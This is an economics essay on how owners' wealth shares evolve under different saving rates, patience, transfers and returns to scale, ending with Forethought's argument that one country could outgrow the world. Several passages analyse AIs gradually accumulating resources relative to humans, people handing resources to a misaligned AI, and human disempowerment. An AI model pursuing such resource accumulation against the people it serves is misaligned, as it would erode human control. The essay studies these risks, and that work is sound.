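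A pause, by contrast, does more damage when growth is faster. A year of inactivity loses an owner 5% of relative wealth when growth is 5%, and more than twelve times as much when growth is 100%. According to Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), it is plausible that the economy could double in a matter of weeks at the limits of technology. If wealth doubled every four weeks, an owner who was inactive for a year would miss thirteen doublings, and its odds would fall by a factor of about 8,000. An owner who expects such an acceleration and wants time to think would do better to take that time early.

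Fast growth can also make a lasting loss look temporary. Forethought discusses a country that gives up foreign trade and produces only a third as much for a while. If output doubles every year or every week, the country soon returns to its previous size. In that scenario the other countries suffer the same setback, so relative sizes don't change. But if only one owner lost two thirds of its wealth, and wealth doubled every year, that owner would have its old wealth back in about nineteen months, while the ratio of its wealth to everyone else's would still be a third of what it was.

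These figures for delays assume that the growth rate depends on the date, as it would if every owner could use the latest technology as soon as it existed. If each owner instead has to go through the stages of development itself, one that starts a year late stays a year behind, and its odds depend on how much its rival has grown over the past year. The odds are 0.90 while the rival grows at 10% and fall to 0.37 once it grows at 100%. A single delay can therefore keep reducing an owner's share for as long as growth accelerates. The late starter might escape this by copying technologies that the leader had to discover. Forethought considers such copying a fairly convincing reason to doubt that a leading country would automatically outgrow the rest.

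## Owners who spend more on the present, and what can stop their decline

An owner who spends wealth on the present, whether on concerts, hospitals or its own comfort, pays a values tax compared with a growth maximizer, which reinvests everything. Its wealth can grow more slowly even if both own the same machines and take the same risks. Christiano has made two claims about this cost that seem to conflict. In 2013 he argued that people who care mostly about the near term will eventually have little influence, which sounds like a growth-rate effect. In 2019 he argued that AIs that care more about the long term than humans do would gain only a one-time advantage, which is a level effect.

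### Selection for patience

The first claim comes from *Why might the future be good?* (2013), in which Christiano disputes the idea that competition breeds selfishness. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has the same reasons to gather and defend resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of themselves. If the altruist spent everything on making people happy today, the selfish person would take over the universe unopposed. An altruist who cares about the distant future will therefore expand first and spend resources on making people happy later.

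Christiano argues that competition rewards patience. Patient investors accumulate more wealth. People who care about posterity may have more children, and those who care about government a century from now will work on that while others try to win this year. He concludes that the most influential people in a thousand years will be those who cared today about what happens then.

He offers two explanations for why little in history looks like this. First, animals, including humans to a large extent, don't plan backward from distant goals, so evolution gave them appetites that led them to multiply without planning to. Second, values are passed on imperfectly. Children form their own, and a foundation's staff slowly shift its values toward those of the people available to hire. Machines that planned ahead and passed on their values intact would remove both obstacles.

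Christiano found this encouraging, because he expected people's wishes for the distant future to be fairly benign. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, replies that fanatics can be patient too. In one of his simulations, 1% of the population starts with benign long-term values, 0.2% are fanatics, and everyone else cares mainly about the present. The benign group spreads 50% faster than the majority, and the fanatics 80% faster. The benign group climbs to just over 20% of the population and then declines, while the fanatics keep gaining. Owners who are more patient than almost everyone can therefore still lose nearly all their share to a small group that is even more patient. Crawford thinks it implausible that a fanatical movement would keep such a lead forever, but equally implausible that the benign group would always outpace every fanatical one.

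### One purse or two

The second claim rests on a simplification. In the 2019 post on strategy-stealing, Christiano suggests considering only people's preferences about the long term. Someone who cares less than average about the long term then has less weight in the mix of long-term preferences, but the wealth they devote to the long term competes on equal terms with everyone else's.

In his example of an AI with 1% of the world's resources and humans with 99%, suppose the AI saves everything, while the humans save a tenth and use up the rest. The humans' savings are then 9.9 times as large as the AI's wealth. If both grow at the same rate, that ratio doesn't change, and 91% of all long-term wealth serves human purposes instead of 99%. If the two sides had started equal, the humans would end up with 9% instead of 50%. In both cases, the ratio of human to AI wealth falls tenfold once and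 then stays constant.

This also reconciles the two claims. Near-term preferences do lose their influence, because people spend the wealth that serves them. The wealth that serves long-term preferences survives as long as it stays in a separate fund that nobody draws on for present needs. Without that separation, the one-time advantage becomes permanent.

Imagine an owner with 100 units of wealth and a rival with the same amount, both earning 10% a year. The owner puts 10 units in a purse for the future and never touches it. It puts 90 in a purse for the present, and each year spends 2% of whatever that purse contains. Its odds against the rival, counting both purses, are:

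odds with two purses = 0.1 + 0.9 × e^(−0.02*t*)

Now suppose that the owner pools its wealth continually and divides it 90 to 10 again. It spends 1.8 units in the first year, just as before, and its stated priorities are identical. But it now spends 1.8% of *all* its wealth every year, so:

odds with one purse = e^(−0.018*t*)

After a century, the owner with two purses has 18% of the combined wealth and the owner with one has 14%. After five centuries, they have 9% and about 0.01%. The owner with two purses passes the finite-sum test because the purse it spends from makes up less and less of its wealth, while the owner with one fails because it spends a constant fraction of its wealth.

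"Devoting a tenth of one's resources to the future" could also mean saving a tenth of each year's income. At a 10% return, the wealth of an owner who did this would grow at 1% a year, a fractional drag of 90%. If the owner and its rival started with equal wealth, the owner would have about 1% of their combined wealth after fifty years.

Keeping the purses separate is hard because the owner's successors must also respect the division. If each generation of heirs divides the inherited fund 90 to 10 again and spends the larger part, the odds fall tenfold every generation. Trammell and Patel expect people in an automated economy to invest more in "commitment technology" for this reason. Family trusts can already prevent descendants from spending inherited wealth quickly, and AI agents may be easier to bind to a policy than humans are. But governments can undo such arrangements. One or two centuries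 ago, most Western countries abolished the fee tail, which kept estates within a family.

The law can also require spending. American foundations generally have to pay out at least 5% of their assets each year. Trammell and Patel argue that this minimum will become nearly meaningless when interest rates are many times higher. It would hardly slow a foundation's growth at those rates, but the foundation's wealth would still halve every 14 years relative to that of an owner who paid out nothing, whatever interest rate both earned.

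### How much a one-time advantage could cost

The cryptographer Wei Dai objected in the comments on Christiano's post that even a one-time advantage might matter a great deal. If people would, after enough reflection, wish they had put far more weight on the long term, their actual choices could forfeit much of the universe's potential value. Dai was also unsure that the advantage would be given only once.

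The size of the loss depends on how little people set aside. In the example with a 1% AI, setting aside a tenth leaves humans with 91% of long-term wealth, but setting aside a thousandth leaves them with only 9%. Christiano did not dispute this in his reply. He said he also worried about people who neither understand nor care about the long-term future, and about AI giving them new opportunities to spoil it. He was particularly concerned that people might hand resources to an AI with bad aims because it seemed a good idea at the time. Giving resources to a rival is worse than wasting them, because it also increases the rival's share. If two owners have 50 units each and one wastes 10, its odds are 40 to 50, or 0.8. If it gives those 10 to its rival, its odds are 40 to 60, or 0.67.

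Dai also objected that an obedient AI, which respects its user's mistakes, will do worse than one that understands the user's deeper goals and plans for them. Christiano answered that he has broad instructions in mind, such as to make money and ensure that the user keeps control of it. An AI with those instructions would build up the fund for the future. But if its owner later asked it to pool the funds and spend more, an obedient AI would do so.

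### Patience and accuracy on one scale

In the market model that Blume and Easley survey, fully rational traders choose to fund their consumption from the same wealth they invest. Each trader has a discount factor, β, the weight it gives to the next period's satisfaction relative to this period's. Satisfaction is logarithmic, so doubling consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction however rich the trader is. The trader's best plan is to spend a fraction 1 − β of its wealth each period and invest the rest. If a period is a year, a trader with a discount factor of 0.98 spends 2% of its wealth each year, and a trader with 0.97 spends 3%.

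The traders invest by betting on which of two events, A or B, will occur in each period, and a logarithmic trader divides its bets according to the probabilities it believes in. All traders pay the same prices, so the prices cancel when one divides one trader's wealth by another's:

new wealth ratio = old wealth ratio × (β₁/β₂) × (*p*₁/*p*₂)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two traders assigned to the event that actually occurred. If the traders agree about the probabilities, only their patience matters. With discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, the less patient trader's odds fall by about 1% a year and halve in 68 years. If that trader started with half the wealth, they have 26% after a century.

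Now suppose the traders are equally patient, but one believes that A has a 57% chance when the true chance is 50%. Its wealth relative to that of a trader who knows the truth rises by 14% each time A occurs, since 0.57/0.50 is 1.14, and falls by 14% each time B occurs. After one A and one B, it has 1.14 × 0.86, or 98%, of its earlier relative wealth, so it too loses about 1% per period.

Blume and Easley combine the two costs in a survival index:

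survival index = log β − *I*

*I* is the information distance (or Kullback-Leibler distance) between the trader's beliefs and the truth. It is the average, weighted by the true probabilities, of the logarithm of the ratio of each event's true probability to the trader's estimate. It is zero only if the beliefs are correct. For the 57% belief it is 0.0099, while reducing the discount factor from 0.98 to 0.97 lowers the index by 0.0103. The growth gap between two logarithmic traders is the difference between their indices. The following table compares four such traders, with the first as the baseline. The odds assume that the traders start with equal wealth and that each event occurs in half of the periods.

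| Discount factor | Believed chance of A (truth: 50%) | Survival index | Odds against the first trader after 100 periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50% | −0.0202 | 1 |
| 0.98 | 57% | −0.0301 | 0.37 |
| 0.97 | 50% | −0.0305 | 0.36 |
| 0.97 | 57% | −0.0404 | 0.13 |

The wealth of the patient trader with the wrong beliefs grows very slightly faster than that of the impatient trader with the right ones, so patience can compensate for error. With luck, the mistaken trader can even finish ahead of an equally patient trader who knows the truth, and the chance of this is still about one in four over 100 periods. But an impatient trader with the same beliefs as a more patient one falls further behind every year, regardless of luck.

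Blume and Easley prove that a trader's consumption goes to zero over time if another trader has a higher index. Under their conditions, this holds for a wide range of tastes, including very different attitudes to risk.

The decline may take a long time. Yan's *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) studies investors who disagree about how fast the economy grows. Yan gives each investor an index that measures disadvantages, and the investor with the lowest index survives. If all investors have the same preferences, those with incorrect beliefs cannot survive in the limit, but in his calibrations selection is "excessively slow". If preferences differ even slightly, an investor who is persistently and substantially wrong can come to dominate the market.

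### When the most patient trader does not win

One of the theorem's two conditions is that the total amount available for consumption stays below a fixed ceiling, which rules out lasting growth. If all traders have logarithmic utility, the theorem holds without this condition. Otherwise, the outcome in a growing economy also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses value to people as they get richer.

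When consumption doubles, an additional unit becomes worth half as much to a logarithmic trader, but it might become worth only a quarter as much to another trader. The second trader has less reason to save for a time when it expects to be richer. Blume and Easley extend the survival index to such cases by adding a term that depends on the growth rate. If the second trader has a discount factor of 0.98 and the logarithmic trader has 0.97, the logarithmic trader is less patient but still wins whenever total consumption grows faster than about 1% a year. So caring more about the future does not guarantee a larger share in a fast-growing economy, because the trader who saves more wins, whatever its reason for saving.

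The other condition is that markets are complete, meaning that traders can buy and sell claims on every possible event at every date. Blume and Easley cite an example in which the only assets are money and one risky investment, and the market drives out a patient trader with correct beliefs. In *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, Coury and Sciubba (2009) construct the opposite case, in which an impatient trader with incorrect beliefs survives. They begin with two traders who each live on their own income and see no reason to trade. They then make one trader less patient and change her beliefs so that she still sees no reason to trade at the going prices. Her incorrect beliefs make her assets look just attractive enough to keep, so she never trades and cannot lose her wealth to the other trader.

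In a complete market, an owner can sell her future income in advance. Traders in Blume and Easley's theorem receive new income in every period, but the impatient ones still vanish because they have already sold that income to the patient ones. Future income therefore protects an owner only if she cannot or will not spend it in advance.

### Wages

For most people that income is a wage. Robert Becker's *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium with Heterogeneous Households* (1980) shows that when households differ in patience and cannot borrow against future earnings, the most patient household ends up with all the capital and the others live on their wages. As capital accumulates, its return falls until it is just enough to compensate the most patient household for waiting. That return is too low for the other households, so they gradually spend their savings.

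An impatient household's share of capital thus goes to zero, but its wages keep its share of income above zero. Suppose two households earn equal wages and 30% of all income goes to capital. The household without capital still gets half of the other 70%, or 35% of the total. If capital's share rose to 99%, the same household would get 0.5%.

Wages can also protect people's share of wealth. Joseph Stiglitz (1969) showed in *Distribution of Income and Wealth Among Individuals* that fortunes tend to converge when everyone earns the same wage, saves by the same rule and gets the same return, because a wage adds proportionally more to a small fortune. Suppose two households each earn 10 units a year in wages and 5% on their wealth, and save a fifth of their income. In the first year, a household that starts with 10 units of wealth saves 2.1 and its wealth grows by 21%, while one that starts with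 100 saves 3 and its wealth grows by only 3%.

The same mechanism can halt the decline of a household that saves less. Suppose wages grow at 3% a year, along with the rest of the economy, and capital earns 5%. If one household always saves 30% of its income and the other 15%, the first household's wealth settles at 20 times its yearly wage and the second's at about 7 times. The second household permanently keeps a quarter of all wealth because it saves by habit, whatever the return. Becker's households lose everything in similar circumstances because they base their saving on the return and stop when it is too low.

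Trammell and Patel think wages restrained inequality in the past. They reject the economist Thomas Piketty's view that capital has long been an easy substitute for labor, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that suggests otherwise, at least for the United States. Wages also helped poor countries catch up. For about 75 years, these countries have on average grown faster than rich ones because they had plenty of underused labor to combine with imported machines. Within countries, young people without capital could save some of their pay and retire with a modest fortune.

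Full automation would weaken all these effects, even if some people still worked for high pay. To stop an owner's decline, the wage has to grow as fast as the rival's wealth. A constant income has the opposite effect of a fixed cost. It raises the owner's wealth relative to the rival's once, but a gap in growth rates still erodes that ratio.

### Payments from the faster-growing owner

An income that does keep pace is a fixed fraction of the rival's own wealth. Suppose that the rival pays the burdened owner a fraction θ (theta) of its wealth every year, and that the burdened owner adds the money to its capital. With *g* for the rival's growth rate before the payment and *d* for the growth gap:

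yearly change in rival's wealth = (*g* − θ) × rival's wealth

yearly change in burdened owner's wealth = (*g* − *d*) × its own wealth + θ × rival's wealth

It follows that the share odds change each year by:

θ − (*d* − θ) × odds

If θ is smaller than *d*, the odds stop changing when they reach θ/(*d* − θ). Converting these odds into a share gives a simple result:

long-run wealth share = θ/*d*

When the burdened owner's wealth grows at 9% a year and the rival's at 10%, a yearly payment from the rival of 0.2% of the rival's wealth holds the burdened owner's share at 20%. At that share the rival is four times as rich, so the payment adds 0.8% a year to the burdened owner's wealth, and both grow at 9.8%. An owner who starts with 1% of all wealth also rises to 20%.

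The burdened owner's share approaches its long-run level slowly. Starting from equal wealth, the owner has 37% after one century and 21% after five centuries. Without the payments, it would have 27% and 0.7%. If the gap were five percentage points, as it might be for an owner who lives well on its capital, the same payment would sustain a long-run share of only 4%. A payment equal to or larger than the whole gap would eventually give the burdened owner nearly all the wealth.

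Christiano mentioned something like this in 2019, noting that a majority might tax away the savers' advantage. Under the formula, the tax could be small but would have to last as long as growth did. The result also depends on what the recipients do with the money. If they spend half of each payment and save the rest, the long-run share in the example falls from 20% to 11%. If they spend all of it, they end up with an income but no capital, like Becker's households. Impatient recipients may also spend future payments if they can borrow against them.

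The kind of tax matters too. Trammell and Patel consider a flat consumption tax whose revenue the government pays out in equal lump sums. Under constant returns this tax causes no inefficiency, but it still leaves capital completely concentrated in the limit. A growth maximizer that never consumes would never pay it. They write that, to spread ownership, the present value of a person's future tax bill must be a larger proportion of a larger fortune.

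Another suggestion is a minimum spending rate, which would work like a 100% tax on saving above some limit. If every owner had to spend at least as large a fraction of its wealth as the burdened owner does, the growth gap would disappear. The burdened owner's share of wealth would then stop falling, though it would not regain what it had already lost.

### Whether the payments would last

Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) highlights Trammell and Patel's claim that a global, progressive tax on capital is "essentially the only way to prevent inequality from growing extreme" once labor's share of income has fallen to zero. If they are right, an owner who depends on payments also depends on such a tax.

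Trammell and Patel themselves expect such a tax to be hard to enforce, since capital can move to wherever taxes are lower. Owners can move it by replacing worn-out equipment somewhere else, and equipment is wearing out faster. A common rule of thumb was that capital loses 5 to 10% of its value a year, but one estimate for specialized AI chips is 30%. Robot factories also need no local workforce, so they could operate at sea or in space, outside any country's jurisdiction. A country that attracted enough capital might outgrow all the others combined, and their sanctions might then no longer deter it.

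Land and other natural resources cannot move, but they currently account for only about 5% of global income. Trammell and Patel conclude that taxing them would not be enough to limit inequality. Such a tax could still do much to offset a small growth gap. If wealth earns 10% a year, 5% of that income is 0.5% of wealth. If the rival paid 0.5% of its wealth to the burdened owner each year, the burdened owner could hold a 50% share of wealth when the growth gap was one percentage point, and a 10% share when it was five.

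A tax also needs a government able and willing to collect it. Trammell and Patel think democracy could survive full automation, because people no longer needed for production might still be able to do enough damage to demand a say. A commenter on their essay, who helped write the work on gradual disempowerment, found this unconvincing. The commenter argued that biological weapons mostly threaten humans, so a state has less to fear from such weapons the more it relies on machines. If the threat did work, states would have a reason to want fewer people to be free. The commenter also doubted that humans would keep owning capital at all, since AIs would know more about which new forms of capital were worth holding.

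Successful redistribution would change which groups gain share. Trammell and Patel note that if governments permanently capped the ratio between the highest and the median income, the people with the most children could come to dominate. A group that received payments for each member could increase its share by growing in number, even if it saved very little.

The same commenter complained that economists treat preferences as fixed, although culture shapes them. Blume and Easley likewise do not consider that traders might learn from one another. A burdened owner might see its share falling and begin to save more. If its growth gap started at one percentage point a year and halved every 35 years, its odds would fall by 40% in total, and an owner who began with half of the wealth would keep 38%. But it would do so by gradually giving up the spending its values called for.

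## How returns to scale change the result

The contrast between a one-time loss and a constant drag depends on constant returns to scale. If an owner's growth slows as it gets richer, a constant drag may lower its share by only a limited amount, and the owner can recover fully from a one-time loss. If growth speeds up as an owner gets richer, even a small one-time loss can reduce its share to nearly zero.

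### Diminishing returns in separate economies

Suppose each owner has a separate economy with its own workers, and the two economies neither trade nor invest in each other. In Solow's model, each economy reinvests a fixed fraction *s* of its output. Each extra machine adds less output than the last, because the number of workers does not rise with the number of machines. The capital share, α (alpha), describes how quickly this benefit fades, since 1% more capital yields α% more output. Economists usually put α at about one third.

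Part of the investment only keeps the economy where it is, by replacing worn-out machines and equipping a workforce that is growing in size or skill. Suppose this takes a fraction *m* of the capital stock each year. If capital and output are measured per unit of labor, adjusted for productivity, then:

output = capital^α

yearly change in capital = *s* × output − *m* × capital

Capital grows as long as the first term is larger. But output rises more slowly than capital, so upkeep eventually absorbs all the investment. Setting the yearly change to zero gives:

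long-run capital = (*s*/*m*)^(1/(1−α))

long-run output = (*s*/*m*)^(α/(1−α))

Suppose the burdened owner's reinvestment rate *s* is 0.9 times its rival's. With a capital share of one third, the exponent on *s* is 1.5 for capital and 0.5 for output, so the burdened owner ends up with 85% of the rival's capital and 95% of its output. Both economies then grow at the same rate, which depends only on labor and technology. The burdened owner has fewer machines per worker, so each machine produces more, which makes up for the lower reinvestment rate. With a capital share of 0.9, the difference is still a level effect, but a much larger one. The exponents rise to 10 and 9, and the burdened owner ends up with 35% of the rival's capital and 39% of its output.

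A one-time loss does not even have a level effect in this model. If *m* is 6% and the capital share is one third, an owner who scraps 20% of its machines is 10% behind after 17 years and less than half a percent behind after a century. *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models* (Jones, 1995) suggests this kind of recovery as an explanation for the rapid postwar growth of countries that the Second World War had badly damaged. Japan's income per person grew about four percentage points a year faster between 1950 and 1987 than between 1900 and 1929, and its growth slowed over the postwar decades.

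These results assume that the economies are separate. If both owners invest in the same economy, each machine earns the same return whoever owns it, so having fewer machines does not raise the burdened owner's return to offset its lower reinvestment. If the rival's yearly investment equals 6% of its capital, the burdened owner's equals 5.4%, and the gap of 0.6 percentage points persists even though returns diminish for the economy as a whole. Wages or transfers might still halt the decline in the burdened owner's share. An owner's share therefore depends on how returns vary with the owner's own wealth, and the total amount of capital in the world may be irrelevant.

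### From a large level effect to a growth-rate effect

As the capital share approaches one, the exponents in the long-run formulas increase without limit, and so does the eventual loss. At exactly one, output equals a constant *A* times the capital stock *K*, which economists call the AK model. Capital then grows at a constant rate of *sA* minus the rate at which it wears out, where *s* is the share of output reinvested, so the capital of an owner who reinvests less grows more slowly forever.

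The table below shows the burdened owner's capital as a percentage of its rival's. The two start with equal capital in separate economies. The rival's yearly investment equals 6% of its capital, and the burdened owner reinvests 10% less from the first day.

| Capital share (α) | After 20 years | After 100 years | After 500 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 92% | 86% | 85% | 85% |
| 0.9 | 89% | 63% | 37% | 35% |
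| 0.95 | 89% | 59% | 20% | 12% |
| 1 (AK) | 89% | 55% | 5% | 0% |

The last three rows match to the nearest percentage point for the first twenty years. An owner could therefore watch its share fall for twenty years without being able to tell whether the decline would ever stop.

Rebelo's *Long Run Policy Analysis and Long Run Growth* (1990) is the best-known analysis of taxes in such an economy. A tax on investment affects growth in the same way as making machines less productive, so it permanently lowers the growth rate. A constant tax on consumption lowers only the level of consumption, because it makes spending equally expensive at every date and so gives nobody a reason to save less. An income tax falls on both investment and consumption, so it also slows growth. A related paper, King and Rebelo's *Public Policy and Economic Growth*, found that raising the income tax rate by 10% can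 reduce welfare 40 times as much in a model of this kind as in one like Solow's.

Rebelo's distinction also applies to values. An owner who insists on ethically made luxuries, but spends no more on them in total than others spend on ordinary ones, gets fewer luxuries, but their wealth grows just as fast. Insisting on ethically made factories slows growth, because the same investment buys fewer factories, which then produce fewer new ones.

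Depreciation makes the second kind of cost larger than it looks. If machines lose 5% of their value each year, an owner has to invest 15% of its capital each year to grow at 10%. Investing a tenth less, or 13.5%, reduces growth to 8.5%, a fractional drag of 15%. If the capital is AI chips that lose 30% of their value each year, the owner has to invest 40% to grow at 10%. Investing a tenth less then reduces growth to 6%, a fractional drag of 40%.

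### What past growth suggests

Jones tested the AK model against the history of rich countries. A trend fitted to American income per person between 1880 and 1929 predicts its 1987 level to within about 5%. Average growth was 1.81% a year before 1929 and 1.75% after, although schooling, trade and many other supposed causes of growth had changed a great deal. Between the early 1950s and the late 1980s, investment in equipment rose from just over 4% of output to more than 7% in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. In an AK economy, growth should have accelerated, but it stayed the same or slowed.

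Jones found no evidence in data from fifteen countries that higher investment raises growth permanently. Assuming it does not, Jones estimated that a lasting increase in investment of one percentage point of output speeds up growth for less than eight years and leaves income per person about 1% higher. Solow's model predicts a 1.3% increase in income per person if the capital share is a quarter.

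*Capital Accumulation and Growth*, by contrast, uses a large panel of countries and finds that those with higher investment grow faster even in the long run. The American data are also too imprecise to detect a small effect. Jones's comparison of growth before and after the Depression and the war is uncertain by almost two percentage points in each direction, while a 10% reduction in a 2% growth rate is only 0.2 points. Still, Jones's results make it unlikely that an owner in today's economy would suffer a large and permanent growth gap just because its country invests less.

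### Automation and the factors that remain scarce

An automated economy might behave differently, because labor is the main limit on the usefulness of extra capital today. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, start from the case where machines can replace workers completely. The *A* of the AK model is then the number of machines one machine can build in a year. If *A* also rises as technology improves, growth accelerates. For example, robots might double in number one year and triple the next.

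Trammell and Patel take the steadiness of past growth as evidence that labor is still a bottleneck. If labor were not a bottleneck, each improvement in technology could have raised the growth rate permanently. Jones's findings are therefore to be expected before full automation, and they give little evidence of what would happen after it.

Trammell and Korinek argue that the change will probably come eventually even if robots never get cheaper. As long as a machine can do all human work at *some* price, rising wages will one day make it worth buying. But someone also has to finance the machines, and Edhan and Hellman (2026) point out in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* that part of today's investment comes from workers' savings, which automation may reduce. They define "automation breakaway" as the condition in which savings from machine income, including income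 from AI that works like labor, are enough to pay for further automation. The timing of the transition therefore depends on how much the owners of machines save as well as on what the machines can do.

This may not happen soon. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, describe three possible paths to 2030, labeled modest, substantial and extreme. On the modest path, AI adds less than half a percentage point to economic growth by that year.

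Land, energy and minerals could bring back diminishing returns. If adding machines always required more of some resource in fixed supply, growth would eventually stop. Trammell and Korinek doubt that this will happen soon. The share of income that goes to natural resources is small and not noticeably rising, and humanity uses energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the Earth's surface.

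Their middle case is Solow's model with land in place of labor, a capital share of 95% and a land share of 5%. Long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the land share. If technology improves by 1% a year, the economy grows at 20% a year, compared with 1.5% when the capital share is one third. A burdened owner that has its own land and reinvests 10% less than its rival ends up with 12% of the rival's capital, as in the third row of the table, or 11% of the two owners' combined capital.

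The decline eventually stops, but only after a great deal of growth. At 20% growth and 5% wear, the burdened owner still has 36% of the rival's capital after 55 years, by which time the rival's capital has grown about 60,000-fold. In an AK economy with the same initial investment, the burdened owner would have 25%. For most practical purposes, an economy in which land receives 5% of income can be treated as having constant returns.

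Rebelo's version of the AK model is less restrictive, since land can be essential for consumer goods without limiting growth. Growth requires only a "core" of capital goods that can be produced without using land directly or indirectly. An automated economy on Earth would probably not meet this condition exactly, because robots and solar panels take up space and contain minerals.

With returns this close to constant, poor countries would find it harder to catch up. Trammell and Patel expect that countries' incomes per person would stay roughly proportional to their initial capital per person. A country that lost a fifth of its capital would no longer recover its relative position as Japan did.

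### When larger owners grow faster

Returns may even increase with an owner's wealth. Trammell and Patel cite Piketty's finding that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with an endowment's initial size. Large funds can hire better managers and choose from more investments. They can also buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19% today. AI might narrow the gap by making private companies easier to value or small savings easier to pool, but Trammell and Patel doubt that the gap would close completely.

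To see what strongly increasing returns would do, suppose that an owner's growth rate is proportional to its wealth, so that the amount it gains each year is proportional to its wealth squared:

yearly change in wealth = *c* × wealth²

Therefore, 1/wealth falls by the same amount, *c*, every year for every owner, so the difference between two owners' values of 1/wealth never changes. If the rival starts with 1 unit and the burdened owner with 0.8, after a one-time loss of 20%, their values of 1/wealth are 1 and 1.25, which differ by 0.25. When the rival has 1,000 units, its 1/wealth is 0.001, so the burdened owner's is 0.251 and its wealth is about 4 units.

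The burdened owner started with 44% of the combined wealth. Its share fell to 22% when the rival had grown tenfold, 3.7% at a hundredfold, and 0.4% at a thousandfold. Under constant returns, the share would have stayed at 44%, and only a 77% drag on the owner's growth rate could have reduced it to 0.4% over the same growth. The one-time loss acted like a growth-rate effect because losing wealth also reduced the owner's ability to grow. Even a 1% loss would leave the owner with 8% of the combined wealth by the time the rival had grown a thousandfold.

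Growth like this cannot continue for long. If the rival starts at 10% a year, the formula puts its wealth at 1,000 units just before the end of the tenth year and at infinity when that year ends. Weaker increasing returns are more plausible, and they reduce the burdened owner's share more slowly. Suppose doubling an owner's wealth raises its growth rate by only 7%, say from 10% to 10.7%. After the same 20% loss, the burdened owner's share is 39% when the rival has grown a thousandfold and 12% when it has grown by a factor of ten billion.

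The damage is limited if returns stop rising once wealth passes some level. Suppose owners earn 5% on fortunes below 100 units and 10% on fortunes of 100 or more. If the rival starts with 100 and the burdened owner with 80, the burdened owner needs four and a half years to reach 100. In that time its wealth falls from 0.8 to 0.64 of the rival's, and the ratio then stays there because both earn 10%. This may describe the endowments better, since a fund above some size can presumably already hire anyone and buy anything.

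Increasing returns can also favor the burdened owner. Suppose again that the growth rate is proportional to wealth, but that the burdened owner grows 10% more slowly than a growth maximizer of the same size. If it starts with 1.2 units and the growth maximizer starts with 1, its larger size more than offsets the 10% reduction. By the time it has 1,000 units, the growth maximizer has only 13. Any initial advantage of more than about 11% is enough for its relative lead to keep growing. Under constant returns, the growth maximizer would always overtake it eventually.

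Accelerating growth alone does not cause this. Suppose new technology spreads to everyone at once, so that each owner's growth rate is proportional to the *total* wealth of all owners. Growth still accelerates, but all owners grow equally fast at any given time, so the owner that lost 20% keeps its share of 44%.

Technology may also spread incompletely. Suppose each owner's growth rate is proportional to its own wealth plus 90% of the other's. The burdened owner's share then falls from 44% to 42% while the rival's wealth grows a thousandfold, but falls to 1.6% by the time the rival's wealth has grown by a factor of 10³⁰. Once the burdened owner is small, the missing 10% acts as a fractional drag of 10% on its growth rate.

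### Could one country outgrow all the others?

Tom Davidson's essay for Forethought applies this mathematics to countries. Countries now grow roughly exponentially, but Davidson argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he takes to include the automation of physical work, could change this. Countries could then turn output into more labor, and that labor into more output, so their growth rates would keep rising. If this happens, and countries neither trade nor copy one another, the one that starts out largest eventually produces more than 99% of the world's output. Davidson notes that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

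Trade weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States accounts for about a quarter of world output, and the rest of the world could form a bloc three times as large. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everyone else. Davidson thinks the leader in AI might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The ratio of US output to the rest of the world's is now about 1/3, and multiplying that ratio by eight gives a US share of 73%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half of world output.

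No country can make everything it needs. For example, no country could produce advanced computer chips alone without a severe loss of output at first. Davidson replies that a country with more than half of world output could survive a break in trade better than its partners. It might threaten to stop trading to get terms that let it pull ahead, or it might gradually reduce its dependence on the others.

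A majority that pulled ahead in this way could itself split. Davidson imagines a hundred people with equal shares of output. If fifty-one of them form a bloc and outgrow the other forty-nine, twenty-six of the fifty-one could then do the same to the remaining twenty-five. People who foresee this may prefer not to form the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that a government could keep a single country from splitting. If he is right, the owners left behind might be those whose values differed from the majority's, whether or not those values were costly.

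Davidson finds most convincing the objection that followers can copy the leader's technology, which helped Japan and China grow faster than the United States for much of the past century. To block this, a government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales and keep others from taking apart the products they bought. By default, Davidson expects American AI companies to compete to advise German factories on how to build robots, and the robots would then be in Germany.

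A commenter on the Forethought essay replied that people copy at human speed. If the leading country were advancing a hundred times faster than normal, foreign engineers would still need months to understand a new product, which would be obsolete by the time they finished. Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, and that he saw no reason for AI to speed up invention more than imitation. He accepted that a six-month lead might make copying too slow at first. The followers could still catch up if they soon obtained equally good AI and if building up factories and robots took many years. He added that a leader in a hurry would need help from companies such as ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for printing advanced chips, and that ASML could demand a large part of the profits or wait for the leader's competitors.

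Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to keep its technology to itself. He thinks the most likely route is an American-led alliance that extends its controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries.

A country could also gain by claiming resources that nobody owns yet, especially in space, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If countries claimed these resources in proportion to their output, their relative sizes would not change, but a temporary lead could become permanent. Without such claims, the followers would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson is unsure whether a country with 60% of world output could claim more than 90% of the solar system.

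Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace doubts that such a lead would bring political control. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet nuclear weapons prevent the United States from dominating either. Davidson replied that a country so far ahead would probably find a way to disable those weapons at some point.

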